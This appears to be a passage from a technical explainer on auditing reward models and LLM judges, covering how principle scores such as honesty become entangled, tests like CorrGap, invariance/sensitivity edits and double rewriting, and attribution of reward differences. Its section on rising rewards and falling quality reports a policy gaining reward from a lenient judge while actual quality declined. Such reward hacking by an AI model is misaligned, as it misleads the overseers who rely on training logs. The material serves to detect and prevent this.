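ArmoRM has two helpfulness heads, one trained on HelpSteer's human ratings and the other on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept both because the raters and instructions differed. If the scores measure the qualities they are named for, the two helpfulness heads should agree with each other more than the UltraFeedback helpfulness head agrees with the UltraFeedback honesty head. The opposite result would suggest that the UltraFeedback heads had learned GPT-4's general impression of a response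 more than the separate qualities.

### Comparing directions inside the model

The coefficients of an ArmoRM head define a direction, and the head's score depends on how far a response's representation lies along it. The usual measure of how closely two directions match is their cosine similarity:

cos(w_i, w_j) = (w_i · w_j) / (|w_i| |w_j|)

A value of 1 means the directions are identical, so the two heads would rank all responses the same way, while a value of 0 means the directions are perpendicular.

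*reward-lens* compared directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In ArmoRM, the similarities ranged from 0.341 to 0.954, or angles of about 70 to 17 degrees. In Skywork, a reward model with only one score, they ranged from 0.534 to 0.917. ArmoRM's most distinct pair was further apart than any in Skywork, but its most similar pair was also closer together, so having separate heads did not guarantee separate directions.

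These figures cover only four qualities, not all 19 heads, and they may not describe ArmoRM's heads. Skywork has a single head, so its four directions must come from another source. The software can derive a direction from pairs of responses by averaging the difference between the internal representations of the better and worse response. It can also read ArmoRM's coefficients directly, but *reward-lens* does not specify which method produced the ArmoRM figures. An auditor with the public model could settle this by computing all 171 similarities among the 19 heads.

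Even perpendicular heads can produce correlated scores. If one internal number represents honesty, another represents helpfulness, and each head uses only its own number, the heads' cosine similarity is zero. The scores will still correlate if honest responses in the sample are usually helpful too. High cosine similarity is good evidence that two heads are largely redundant, but low similarity doesn't rule out that the internal numbers themselves mix several qualities.

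The same idea works for components that researchers name after training. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo and colleagues found the mixture of heads that best fitted each category of a benchmark and compared the mixtures. They read the correlation of about 0.87 between the mixtures for storytelling and humor as a sign of possible redundancy. The mixtures for scientific rigor and chat were clearly different, with a correlation of −0.46.

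One result in *reward-lens* favors ArmoRM, suggesting that it handles different qualities in somewhat different ways. For each quality, the software listed the ten internal components that contributed most to the score. Any two of ArmoRM's lists had six to eight components in common, compared with nine or ten for Skywork. The evidence is weak because such contributions did not predict the effects of interventions.

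### Accuracy when the qualities diverge

An entangled judge does the most damage when a response is good in one way and bad in others. Li and Chaturvedi (2026) turned this idea into a measure called CorrGap in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*. CorrGap uses texts that people have already rated on several qualities and does not require rewriting them, whereas a deletion test removes content from a response to see which scores change.

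To test a judge's relevance scores for news summaries, for example, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Convert the human ratings to percentiles, so that a summary might be at the 90th percentile for relevance but average the 30th for its other qualities.
2. Take the difference between the two, here 60 points.
3. Among summaries with the same human relevance rating, put the half with the largest differences in a "high" group and the rest in a "low" group.
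4. In each group, calculate the correlation between the judge's relevance scores and the human relevance ratings.

The result is the gap between the two correlations:

CorrGap = | corr(low group) − corr(high group) |

A judge that scores relevance independently should do about equally well in both groups, while one influenced by fluency should do worse in the high group, where fluency is a poor guide to relevance. Splitting the summaries within each relevance rating gives both groups a similar spread of ratings, because a difference in spread could by itself create a gap in performance between them.

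Li and Chaturvedi checked the measure on FactScore, which should show little entanglement. FactScore breaks a summary into small factual claims and counts how many the source article supports, so clumsy writing should hardly affect the count. They compared FactScore with a general judge that explains its reasoning before rating the summary's factual consistency. The figures below are correlations multiplied by 100.

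| Model doing the scoring | FactScore | General judge | FactScore, without the control for spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.9 | 20.5 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.6 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.0 | 22.4 | 11.5 |

With the control, all three of the general judge's gaps were statistically significant, and none of FactScore's were. Two of FactScore's gaps became significant without the control, so the control prevented false alarms.

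They then tested ten language models as judges on news summaries, conversations, stories and summaries of reviews. Some judges gave a score directly, some explained themselves first, and some reached a score through a debate between two roles. Average gaps ranged from 11.9 to 21.7, and every combination of model and method had a significant gap on at least some qualities. Wherever the gap was significant, the judge was less accurate in the high group.

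Llama 3.1 8B using debate had the smallest average gap, but its scores had a correlation of only 21.4 with human ratings, so it had little accuracy to lose. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most accurate judge, with a correlation of 43.3, and had an average gap of 15.0. Larger models were generally more accurate but not consistently better at keeping qualities separate. Auditors should therefore ask for both the average gap and the correlation with human ratings.

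Li and Chaturvedi also developed a remedy called DimCheck for judges that explain their scores. In one example, a judge rated a summary's relevance, but its explanation cited factual errors and unclear writing, which concern other qualities. DimCheck has a language model go through the explanation once for each of the other qualities and delete remarks that concern only that quality. The judge then gives a new score based on the edited explanation.

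The table shows the average gap on each task before and after DimCheck.

| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 30.0 → 27.9 | 26.3 → 22.3 | 25.3 → 23.9 |
| Conversations | 13.1 → 12.5 | 10.7 → 9.5 | 10.1 → 8.5 |
| Stories | 11.3 → 11.1 | 11.4 → 10.1 | 11.7 → 10.9 |
| Review summaries | 18.9 → 14.1 | 16.1 → 15.0 | 18.5 → 12.2 |
| Average | 18.3 → 16.4 | 16.1 → 14.2 | 16.4 → 13.9 |

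DimCheck shrank the gaps on every task with almost no change in overall accuracy, while simply telling the judge to ignore other qualities had no consistent effect. But DimCheck removed only 10 to 15% of the average gap, even though its editing seems to have been fairly good. When people compared pairs of explanations, the majority's choice of which one had less irrelevant material matched DimCheck's in 85 to 95% of cases. Much of the influence of other qualities may therefore never appear in the written explanation.

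A developer who uses DimCheck should log both versions of the explanation and both scores. Otherwise, an auditor would see only the cleaned text and might conclude that the judge had never considered anything irrelevant.

Trained heads give no explanations, so DimCheck can't test them, but CorrGap can because it needs only scores and matching human ratings. HelpSteer2 has suitable ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To test an honesty or harmlessness head, an auditor would have to collect new ratings and would need many responses in which honesty and helpfulness diverge.

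### Whether people keep qualities apart any better

CorrGap treats human ratings as the truth, but people also let an overall impression affect every score. Researchers who study exam marking call this the halo effect. For example, a reader who likes an essay's argument may give it a generous mark for grammar.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared halo in AI judges and trained human raters. Essays with good arguments often have good grammar too, so the study first used a statistical model to predict each sub-score from the essay's overall quality, the rater's severity and the category's difficulty. It then measured how strongly the differences between actual and predicted sub-scores correlated across categories. A positive correlation meant that a rater who was unexpectedly generous in one category tended to be generous in the others.

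AI judges showed less halo than human raters when both scored English essays in the same categories. Sunkavalli had the AI judges score two sets of those essays because the planned comparison had used different essays and different rules for the two groups. In that comparison, twelve AI judges averaged 0.26 on Portuguese essays and human raters averaged 0.15 on English essays, which seemed to show more halo in the AI judges.

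| Essay set | AI judges, range | AI judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli still considers the question unresolved. The second comparison was added after the first result was known. The measure is also unstable. The same human raters' halo scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only people, but from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the AI judges.

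The audit is compatible with Li and Chaturvedi's results, because an AI judge can be no worse than a person and still mix up the qualities it scores. But it casts some doubt on human ratings as a standard. Li and Chaturvedi argue that their annotators were largely independent of such influences, since they agreed about equally often in the high and low groups. However, annotators who shared an overall impression would also agree. The 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2 could likewise be partly due to a halo effect.

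A developer could cite the audit to argue that AI scores are as good a basis for training as human ones, but not as evidence that the honesty score is independent of helpfulness.

Sunkavalli also tested a simple change that developers could adopt, which is to have the judge score each category in a separate call instead of all at once. This reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 and helped five of the six judges tested. In Li and Chaturvedi's results, scoring all qualities together raised Qwen's average gap from 16.4 to 20.5, but barely affected Llama's and slightly lowered Gemma's. A log should therefore record whether the judge graded the principles together or separately.

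### Unlabeled information inside a labeled score

Some entanglement arises because it helps a system's final stage. Concept bottleneck models predict in two stages. A bird classifier, for example, might first score concepts such as "has red wing" and "has hooked beak" and then use those scores to identify the species. Concept leakage occurs when a concept score carries information beyond its label and the final prediction uses it. The "red wing" score might vary slightly with the photograph's background, which also helps identify the species.

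Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, applied this design to reward models. Their system scores a response on ten concepts, including honesty, safety and verbosity, and weights the scores according to the prompt:

r(x, y) = w(x) · c(x, y)

Here c(x, y) is the list of concept scores and w(x) is the list of weights. GPT-4o supplied the training labels by choosing the better of two responses on each concept. The system also estimates how uncertain each concept score is, which could help an auditor spot unreliable scores.

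The formula has the same general form as ArmoRM's, but the training differs. ArmoRM's heads were fixed before its gating network learned from preferences, whereas Laguna and colleagues trained the concept scores and the final preference prediction together. Training could therefore make an honesty score reflect anything that helped predict preferences. The response affects the reward only through the ten labeled scores, so anything the labels leave out must change one of those scores to affect the reward.

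Measuring how accurately the scores predict preferences would not show whether they are separate from one another. Laguna and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which concept labels to collect. The best method improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than random selection did, while preference accuracy stayed about the same. They also criticize ArmoRM for not testing its individual concepts and for repeating some of them.

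The language model that supplies the internal representation may also be a source of overlap. Models that had probably seen UltraFeedback during training represented the concepts in strongly correlated ways, and extra concept labels did not improve their performance. For the main experiments, the researchers used Llama 2 7B, which was released before UltraFeedback.

An intervention offers a practical test for harmful leakage. The tester replaces a predicted concept score with the correct value and checks whether the final prediction improves. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

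harm(S) = average error after correcting S − average error before

A positive value means that correct information made the predictions worse. Suppose a response deserves a reward of 0.5, and the system calculates the reward by adding an honesty score to a second, unlabeled number. The honesty score should be 0.5 but is 0.8, and the unlabeled number is −0.3, so the total is still right. Correcting only the honesty score lowers the total to 0.2.

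Researchers disagreed in 2026 about when leakage is safe. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argued that it can be benign, meaning that a model can use the extra information and still respond well to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga proposed two conditions, which apply to models that have a separate channel for unlabeled information:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The unlabeled channel Z holds all the information about the outcome Y that is in the input X but not in the true concept values C.
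- **Localization:** I(Y; C_i | C_−i) ≈ I(Y; Ĉ_i | Z, Ĉ_−i). What concept i adds to the prediction stays in its own predicted score, Ĉ_i, and does not spread into the unlabeled channel. The subscript −i means all the other concepts.

In both formulas, *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, given whatever follows the vertical bar. The gap between the two sides measures how far a model falls short of the condition.

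Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, then proved that these conditions are not enough. They constructed cases in which localization holds exactly and the sufficiency gap is as small as one likes, yet correcting a concept increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount. This happens because the final stage has learned to use the concept and the unlabeled information together, so changing one without the other can cause errors. Passing these two tests therefore can't establish that a particular model's leakage is safe, though the proof doesn't show that all leakage is harmful.

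In the experiments, training a model to do well when every concept is correct reduced the harm from correcting all of them, but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only some. Penalizing the model whenever one more correction increased the error substantially reduced the harm from partial corrections.

An auditor is more likely to make partial corrections, such as disputing one honesty score and leaving the others alone. If the reward then predicts people's preferences less accurately, the original honesty score could still have been wrong. Corrections also did more harm when the labeled concepts covered less of what determined the outcome, which is likely for any reward built from a short list of principles.

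## Testing whether a score responds to what its label names

An honesty score can be distinct from every other score and still not measure honesty. If it only tracked cautious words such as "may" and "possibly", it might be largely unrelated to helpfulness, but adding those words to a response that makes false claims could still raise it. To find out what affects a score, an auditor has to change the response and score it again.

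Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that this takes two kinds of edit. Some edits leave the correct verdict as it was, so the judge's verdict should not change. Others change the correct verdict, so the judge's verdict should change too. The results give two measures:

S (invariance) = share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same

R (sensitivity) = share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes

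Neither invariance to irrelevant edits nor sensitivity to relevant ones means much alone. A judge that approves everything has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, and the reverse is true of a judge that changes its verdict after every edit. Each principle also needs its own set of edits, because an edit can be relevant to one principle and irrelevant to another. Making a response more formal, for example, should affect its score for tone but not its score for honesty.

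### A worked test of an honesty head

An auditor tests a score using the response "Some studies link green tea to a lower risk of cancer, but the evidence is weak." The auditor decides in advance that a difference of less than 0.05 counts as no change and that making the response less honest should lower the score by at least 0.20. The scores below are invented.

| Test | Original or more honest response | Edited or less honest response | Required result | Outcome |
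|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "but the evidence is weak" | 0.80 | 0.74 | Falls by at least 0.20 | Fail |
| Put the answer in bullet points | 0.80 | 0.81 | Changes by less than 0.05 | Pass |
| Add accurate advice on brewing tea | 0.80 | 0.91 | Changes by less than 0.05 | Fail |
| Compare two responses that people rated differently only on honesty | 0.81 | 0.58 | Differs by at least 0.20 | Pass |

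This head's score hardly changes when the honest statement is removed, and it rises when text is added. Length may also explain why the head passed on the human-rated pair. The raters matched the two responses only on the qualities they rated, so the more honest one could be longer.

Human-rated pairs need no editing, but suitable ones may be rare. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94. If the relationship is roughly linear, responses with the same helpfulness rating have only √(1 − 0.94²), or about 34%, of the usual spread in correctness.

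### Judges that miss relevant changes

Chen and colleagues tested whether seven judges could tell when scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach. A judge will look sensitive if its cutoff lets the slightest change flip its verdict, so the researchers asked for graded verdicts and chose cutoffs at which the judges kept their verdicts after at least 90% of irrelevant edits. With those cutoffs, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed them after only 31.9% of relevant ones.

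Some of the relevant edits widened a claim, for example from one group of patients to all patients. Others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". The judges' sensitivity was 12.1 percentage points higher for the edits that widened a claim, and all seven judges showed a gap in that direction. Their lower sensitivity to changes in certainty is a problem for the honesty criterion in the earlier log, which covers whether a response states how strong its evidence is.

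*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers used HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. For each of 493 criteria, another language model wrote one response meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The judge gave the expected opposite verdicts in only 37.7% of pairs. The researchers checked the quality of the pairs, but some responses may still not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended.

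They also tried reversing the criterion without changing the response. For honesty, this would mean asking whether a response hides the strength of its evidence instead of stating it. The judge's verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. An auditor can run this test on any judge that takes written criteria, but not on a trained head, which has no criterion text to reverse.

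In another experiment, classifiers given only the criteria predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. A judge that assesses responses properly could produce the same result, since responses fail difficult criteria more often than easy ones. The reversal tests are stronger evidence because they compare verdicts on the same conversation.

### Credit for missing content

The judges in these experiments did not supply rewards for training, but *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested two that did. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as satisfied. Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit, meaning a high score on a criterion when the response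 lacks the information or action that the criterion requires.

To measure the problem, they took 1,000 responses that the judge had marked correct during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each. In one version, it removed everything that could satisfy the criterion but kept the generic statements. In the other, it removed the generic statements but kept the required content. Two judges then graded the original and edited responses with the instructions used in training. The table shows how many of the awards given to the original responses the edited versions kept.

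| Judge | Awards kept without the required content | Awards kept without generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The right-hand column is a control, because any edit might cause a judge to change some verdicts. Deleting the required content reduced retention by 11.1 points more than the control did for GPT-4o-mini, and by 25.2 points more for GPT-5.4-mini. The judges therefore responded to the required content, but most awards remained after it was deleted.

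The exact rates depend on how well GPT-5.5 deleted the required content. If it left traces, some of the surviving awards were legitimate. Some original responses may also never have contained the required content, in which case there was nothing to delete and the original award was already unjustified.

One such award can change what the policy learns. In the earlier log, response A earned 0.71 in a group that averaged 0.65, and 0.12 of its reward came from honesty. If the text justified none of that credit, A's reward should have been 0.59 and the group's average 0.62. A's advantage would then be negative, and training would discourage the response instead of reinforcing it. Fan and Yoon report that correcting a single award reversed an advantage in this way when they replayed recorded groups.

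### Rising rewards and falling quality

Fan and Yoon also trained a policy, Qwen3-8B, on HealthBench with each of the two judges supplying the reward. They then graded its responses to unseen prompts using different instructions and a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A response counted as satisfying a criterion only if all three agreed that it did.

With both training judges, the reward rose while the panel's scores fell. In a separate check by a stronger model, the share of requirements that the responses fully satisfied fluctuated but declined overall, and vacuous credit continued throughout training. An auditor who saw only the training log would have concluded that the policy was improving.

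Requiring a unanimous panel lowers the scores, but the same rule applied throughout, so it does not readily explain why they fell. The evidence comes from only one training run per setup, and the panel members are language models that may share some of the training judges' faults.

### Requiring evidence before giving credit

Fan and Yoon's remedy, MetaRubric, has the judge give three scores for each criterion. Satisfaction is whether the response meets the requirement, coverage is whether the required information or action is present, and support is whether the response and the permitted evidence back it up. The lowest score becomes the credit:

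credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

A response that doesn't ask where the patient lives should score zero for coverage, so it gets no credit however high its satisfaction score is. A response that gives the wrong sample size for a study covers the point but does not satisfy it, so it should get little credit. If the log keeps all three scores, an auditor can see which one limited the credit.

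However, the same judge gives all three scores, so if it detects a question that isn't there, it could make the same mistake when scoring coverage. Fan and Yoon added a check that does not depend on the judge. They turned facts from the reference answers into multiple-choice questions and kept only those that a small reader model could not answer unaided. The reader then had to answer them from the policy's response alone. If it couldn't, the response had probably left the fact out or stated it unclearly.

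MetaRubric also changes the criteria during training. A vague criterion such as "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts a revision only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to those of a reference panel and a reviewing model confirms that the requirement has not changed. The system also shifts weight toward groups of criteria that the policy often fails.

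The full method achieved higher accuracy than training with a fixed judge on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.4% for Qwen3-4B and from 51.6% to 72.0% for a small Gemma model. Experts labeled the correct answers, so a lenient judge could not have inflated the results.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from requiring evidence. Removing the evidence checks lowered scores by 1.22 points on difficult HealthBench questions and 2.59 points on questions about dental X-rays. Freezing the criteria and weights lowered scores more, by 3.17 and 4.40 points. Fan and Yoon did not repeat the deletion test with the three-part score, so they have not shown directly that this score reduces vacuous credit.

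The changing criteria make an auditor's work harder, because a developer who published only the final version would leave out much of what shaped the policy. Of the 10,448 HealthBench criteria, 45.2% changed at least once during training. When Fan and Yoon trained a policy on only the final version, it scored 9.04 on the difficult HealthBench questions, compared with 13.02 for the full method.

### Edits that change more than intended

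All these tests assume that an edit changes only what the tester meant to change. Language models often make other changes too, such as correcting spelling. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting each response twice, once to change the quality being tested and once to change it back. They then compare the two rewrites and ignore the original:

effect = average of [score of the rewrite with the quality − score of the rewrite without it]

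One test measured whether beginning a movie review with a vowel changed a reward model's score, which it should not. The reviews that began with a vowel also had typos, added for the test. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing those two versions would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the real effect was zero.

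The method works if the unintended changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the score adds to the effect of the quality being tested. An honesty test could easily break the first condition, because adding caveats tends to make a response longer and removing them makes it shorter. The two rewrites would then differ in length, and the auditor would have to control for that separately.

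Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models. They found much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness when they simply compared responses that had a quality with those that lacked it than when they used double rewrites. They suggest that much of the apparent bias toward long answers may come from how people measure it. If so, ArmoRM's correction, which removes the whole correlation with verbosity, might subtract more than length contributes.

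The test is affordable. Rewriting 25,000 movie reviews twice cost about $60.

### Information that a score may not use

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) looked inside the reward model instead of editing responses. Their benchmark, MRMBench, tests whether a reward model's internal numbers contain information about harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they froze the reward model and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict human labels from the numbers in the reward model's last layer. The easy version of the benchmark has two labels per quality, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version has three.

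On the easy version, a reward model called GPM, built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for the benchmark's Llama 3.1 8B baseline. No model did well on every quality, and some of the high accuracies may mean little. Five of the 16 models listed scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which could happen if their probes gave nearly every response the most common label.

Even an accurate probe cannot show that a score uses the information. Suppose a model represents each response with two numbers, h = (honesty, length), and its "honesty" head uses the coefficients w = (0, 1). The head's score is

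w · h = 0 × honesty + 1 × length = length

If a reward model represents a response with two numbers, one for honesty and one for length, a probe can read honesty perfectly from the first even when the score depends only on the second. Making the response more honest without changing its length would then not change the score. The probe's coefficients are fitted separately from those in the head that computes the score, so the probe's success is not evidence about the head's coefficients.

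The same problem affects a second method in the paper, meant to identify the qualities a reward relies on. For each quality, the method groups labeled examples by their internal numbers and finds the center of each group. If a new response lies close to the centers for harmlessness, Wang, Huo and colleagues infer that its reward relies more on harmlessness. A refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb lay close to them, but this shows only that the exchange resembles the examples used to study harmlessness. Showing that the reward relied on harmlessness would require varying how harmless the response is and checking whether the reward changes.

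The distances can still help identify rewards that deserve less trust. Wang, Huo and colleagues trained a policy while discarding responses that were far from every center. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, compared with about 57% after ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random.

They also found that reward models with more accurate probes produced better policies, with correlations above 0.8 for every quality. Their ten reward models differed in size and in the amount of preference data they were trained on, and either difference could improve both the probes and the policies.

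*reward-lens* reports a case in which observing a model's components and intervening on them gave different results. On one pair of responses, components in Skywork's last layers appeared to contribute most to the score, but swapping components' activity between the two responses had the largest effect in the earliest layers. The test used only one pair per quality, so it is better evidence that the two methods can disagree than of how often they do.

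### Why the test data can decide the verdict

A head can pass on one dataset and fail on another. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* shows how large the difference can be for ordinary single-score reward models. In its experiment, the correct reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following. The training sets differed in how strongly the two correlated. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the right response.

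| Correlation in training | Accuracy when test data had the same correlation | Accuracy when the correlation was negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

All four models perform about equally well on familiar data, but the one trained on the most correlated data does much worse when truthfulness and instruction following diverge. The two qualities correlate at 0.63 across UltraFeedback, which supplied some of ArmoRM's training ratings, so testing ArmoRM's truthfulness head on more UltraFeedback responses could miss the same weakness.

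A predictor can also match many of a test set's labels without assessing the quality they name. Chen and colleagues trained predictors that saw only surface features, such as length and formatting, and these matched 55% to 67% of the labels on five public datasets. In RewardBench, the preferred response is never the longer one, a choice meant to prevent a bias toward long answers. As a result, always choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time, and a head that merely preferred short answers would seem to have some skill.

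Human ratings can also contain shared errors. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* treats each rating as a true value plus an error, and assumes that errors in the ratings of individual qualities correlate with errors in overall preference. If people gave polished answers too much credit for correctness in both the training and test data, a head that learned to do the same would look accurate.

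The tests of ArmoRM discussed here evaluate the model as a whole, which is not enough to show whether each of its 19 heads responds to what its label names. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to change the sentiment of responses and then change it back, and found that ArmoRM's rewards did not return to their original distribution. Something other than sentiment had affected the reward, but the result does not show which heads had responded. *reward-lens* found that ArmoRM gave higher rewards to confident wording and Skywork gave lower ones, but it used only two pairs of responses and measured the overall reward.

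Because ArmoRM is public, an auditor could apply double rewriting to each head and record all 19 scores after every edit. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) provides a model for this test, with 18 kinds of human-verified edit for testing judges, each aimed at a particular quality. The auditor would then look for heads whose scores stay the same when their own quality is edited, or change a lot when another quality is edited. Some changes of the second kind are expected. For example, adding a factual error should lower the correctness score and usually the helpfulness score too, because a wrong answer is less useful.

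### Training scores to respond to the right feature

Developers can use the same kinds of edit to train a reward model. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model list the qualities that should matter for an answer, then rewrite answers to improve or worsen one of them. Their system, Crome, trains the reward model to prefer the better version.

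Crome also teaches the model what to ignore by pairing two answers with an unrelated question. Neither one answers the new question, so they should tie, and training pushes their scores closer together. The model thus learns not to reward length or style when the content is irrelevant, and the developer does not have to list every misleading feature in advance.

Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 percentage points, with gains of up to 13.2 points on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. It trains a single overall reward, so these results don't show that training on its edits would produce an honesty head that tracks honesty. A developer could try to adapt the method by training the honesty head to respond to edits that change honesty and to score two answers equally when they differ only in unrelated qualities. An auditor would then need edits from a different source, since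 the head might have learned to recognize the rewriting model's style.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* addresses a problem that arises when different heads learn from different kinds of prompt. It used Anthropic's preference data, in which people judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A model trained on such data can confuse the type of prompt with the principle it is supposed to score. The researchers added synthetic labels so that every response was labeled for both principles, which let them vary how often the prompt type matched the principle.

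They compared a model that received the name of the principle as part of its input with one that had separate heads for helpfulness and harmlessness. A third model had the two heads and an opponent, a small network that tried to work out from the internal numbers which principle applied. Training minimized

preference error − λ × opponent's error

while the opponent tried to reduce its own error. The reward model therefore did better when its internal numbers predicted preferences but gave the opponent little to go on. The setting λ controls how much the opponent matters.

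The separate heads did better than the basic model on prompts from the other principle's data, and the opponent improved results further, especially when prompt type and principle usually matched in training. But when they always matched, all three models scored just below 55% on mismatched examples, close to guessing. The training data then had no harmlessness labels for responses to ordinary requests, so neither separate heads nor an opponent could make up for the missing comparisons.

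## Tracing which principle drove a score and a training update

In the first example, response A scored 0.01 higher than response B, with contributions of +0.15 from helpfulness, −0.12 from honesty and −0.02 from harmlessness. An auditor who trusts the scores can see which principle decided the outcome by leaving out each principle in turn.

| Principle left out | A's lead | Winner |
|---|---|---|
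| None | +0.01 | A |
| Helpfulness | −0.14 | B |
| Honesty | +0.13 | A |
| Harmlessness | +0.03 | A |

Only leaving out helpfulness changes the winner, so helpfulness decided this comparison.

The method comes from earlier work on explaining the choices of reinforcement learning programs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Juozapaitis and others with "reward difference explanations", which compare two possible actions by the amount of each type of reward the program expects from them. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give the same formula for language models trained on weighted criteria:

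r(a) − r(b) = Σ α_j · [z_j(a) − z_j(b)]

Here α_j is criterion j's share of the total weight, and z_j is a response's score on that criterion. The formula is exact for any weighted sum, whether or not each score measures what its label names. If a judge gave A credit for a caveat that A does not contain, like the vacuous credit that Fan and Yoon found, the auditor would correctly calculate the honesty score's contribution, but that score would overstate A's honesty.

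Other aggregation rules may have no single correct way to split a reward difference among the principles. QA-LIGN's reward is the lower of the harmlessness score and the average of all three principle scores. Suppose one response scores 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.6 for honesty and 0.2 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their rewards are 0.2 and 0.6. An auditor could explain the gap by changing the first response's scores into the second's, one at a time. Changing harmlessness first adds 0.5, and changing helpfulness then subtracts 0.1. In the opposite order, helpfulness changes nothing and harmlessness adds 0.4. Both orders account for the whole gap, so the auditor would have to report both or justify choosing one.

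### Why a large weight does not show which principle decided

ArmoRM's gating network sets new weights for every prompt, but both responses to a prompt get the same weights, so the weights alone can't explain why one response won. Each principle contributes to the winner's lead by its weight times the difference between the two responses' scores on it. Suppose the network gives harmlessness a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3. Two responses both score 0.9 on harmlessness, but they score 0.8 and 0.4 on helpfulness. Harmlessness contributes 0.7 × 0 = 0 to the winner's lead, and helpfulness contributes all of it, 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Even a large score difference barely affects the reward if the principle's weight is near zero.

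Gating weights can also be uninformative or misplaced. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang and colleagues found that a conventional mixture of experts weighted all its experts almost equally on every prompt. Even their sparse version often did not give the highest weight to the expert that judged best on broad categories, such as academic and professional questions.

*Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by most of the same researchers, compared gating weights with contributions. The researchers trained a reward model with 20 experts on pairs of Reddit answers. For each expert, they ranked the pairs by the expert's gating weight, by the difference between its scores for the two answers, and by its contribution, which is the gating weight multiplied by that difference. They then examined the top-ranked pairs, using several cutoffs between 1% and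 10%. The table shows how often the expert preferred the same answer as the whole model, and how often removing the expert reversed the model's decision.

| Pairs ranked by | Expert agrees with model | Removal reverses decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gating weight | 77.86% | 8.29% |
| Score difference | 85.59% | 7.51% |
| Contribution | 93.44% | 7.94% |

Contributions are clearly the best guide to which experts favored the response the model chose. Some of that agreement follows from the arithmetic, because an expert with a large contribution pulls the total toward the response it prefers. Checking whether the decision changes when an expert is removed is a stricter test, and on that test contributions did no better than gating weights. In about 92% of the pairs where an expert contributed most, the model would have made the same decision without it.

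A principle can contribute to a result and still fail the removal test, because removing it alone would not change the winner. If three principles contribute +0.2, +0.2 and −0.1, the total is +0.3. Removing either of the first two still leaves +0.1, but removing both leaves −0.1 and reverses the result. An auditor should therefore distinguish between the principle that contributed most and a principle whose removal would have changed the winner.

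The high agreement also depended on how the researchers trained the model, which encouraged each pair to draw large contributions from only a few experts. When they encouraged the same concentration in the gating weights instead, agreement on the pairs ranked by contribution was only 64.49%, and removal reversed just 0.16% of decisions. Wang and colleagues caution that the experts may not match any clean or meaningful preference. The experts are components the model learned from data, so the experiment doesn't show how often a named principle such as honesty would decide a comparison.

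### Looking for causes inside the reward model

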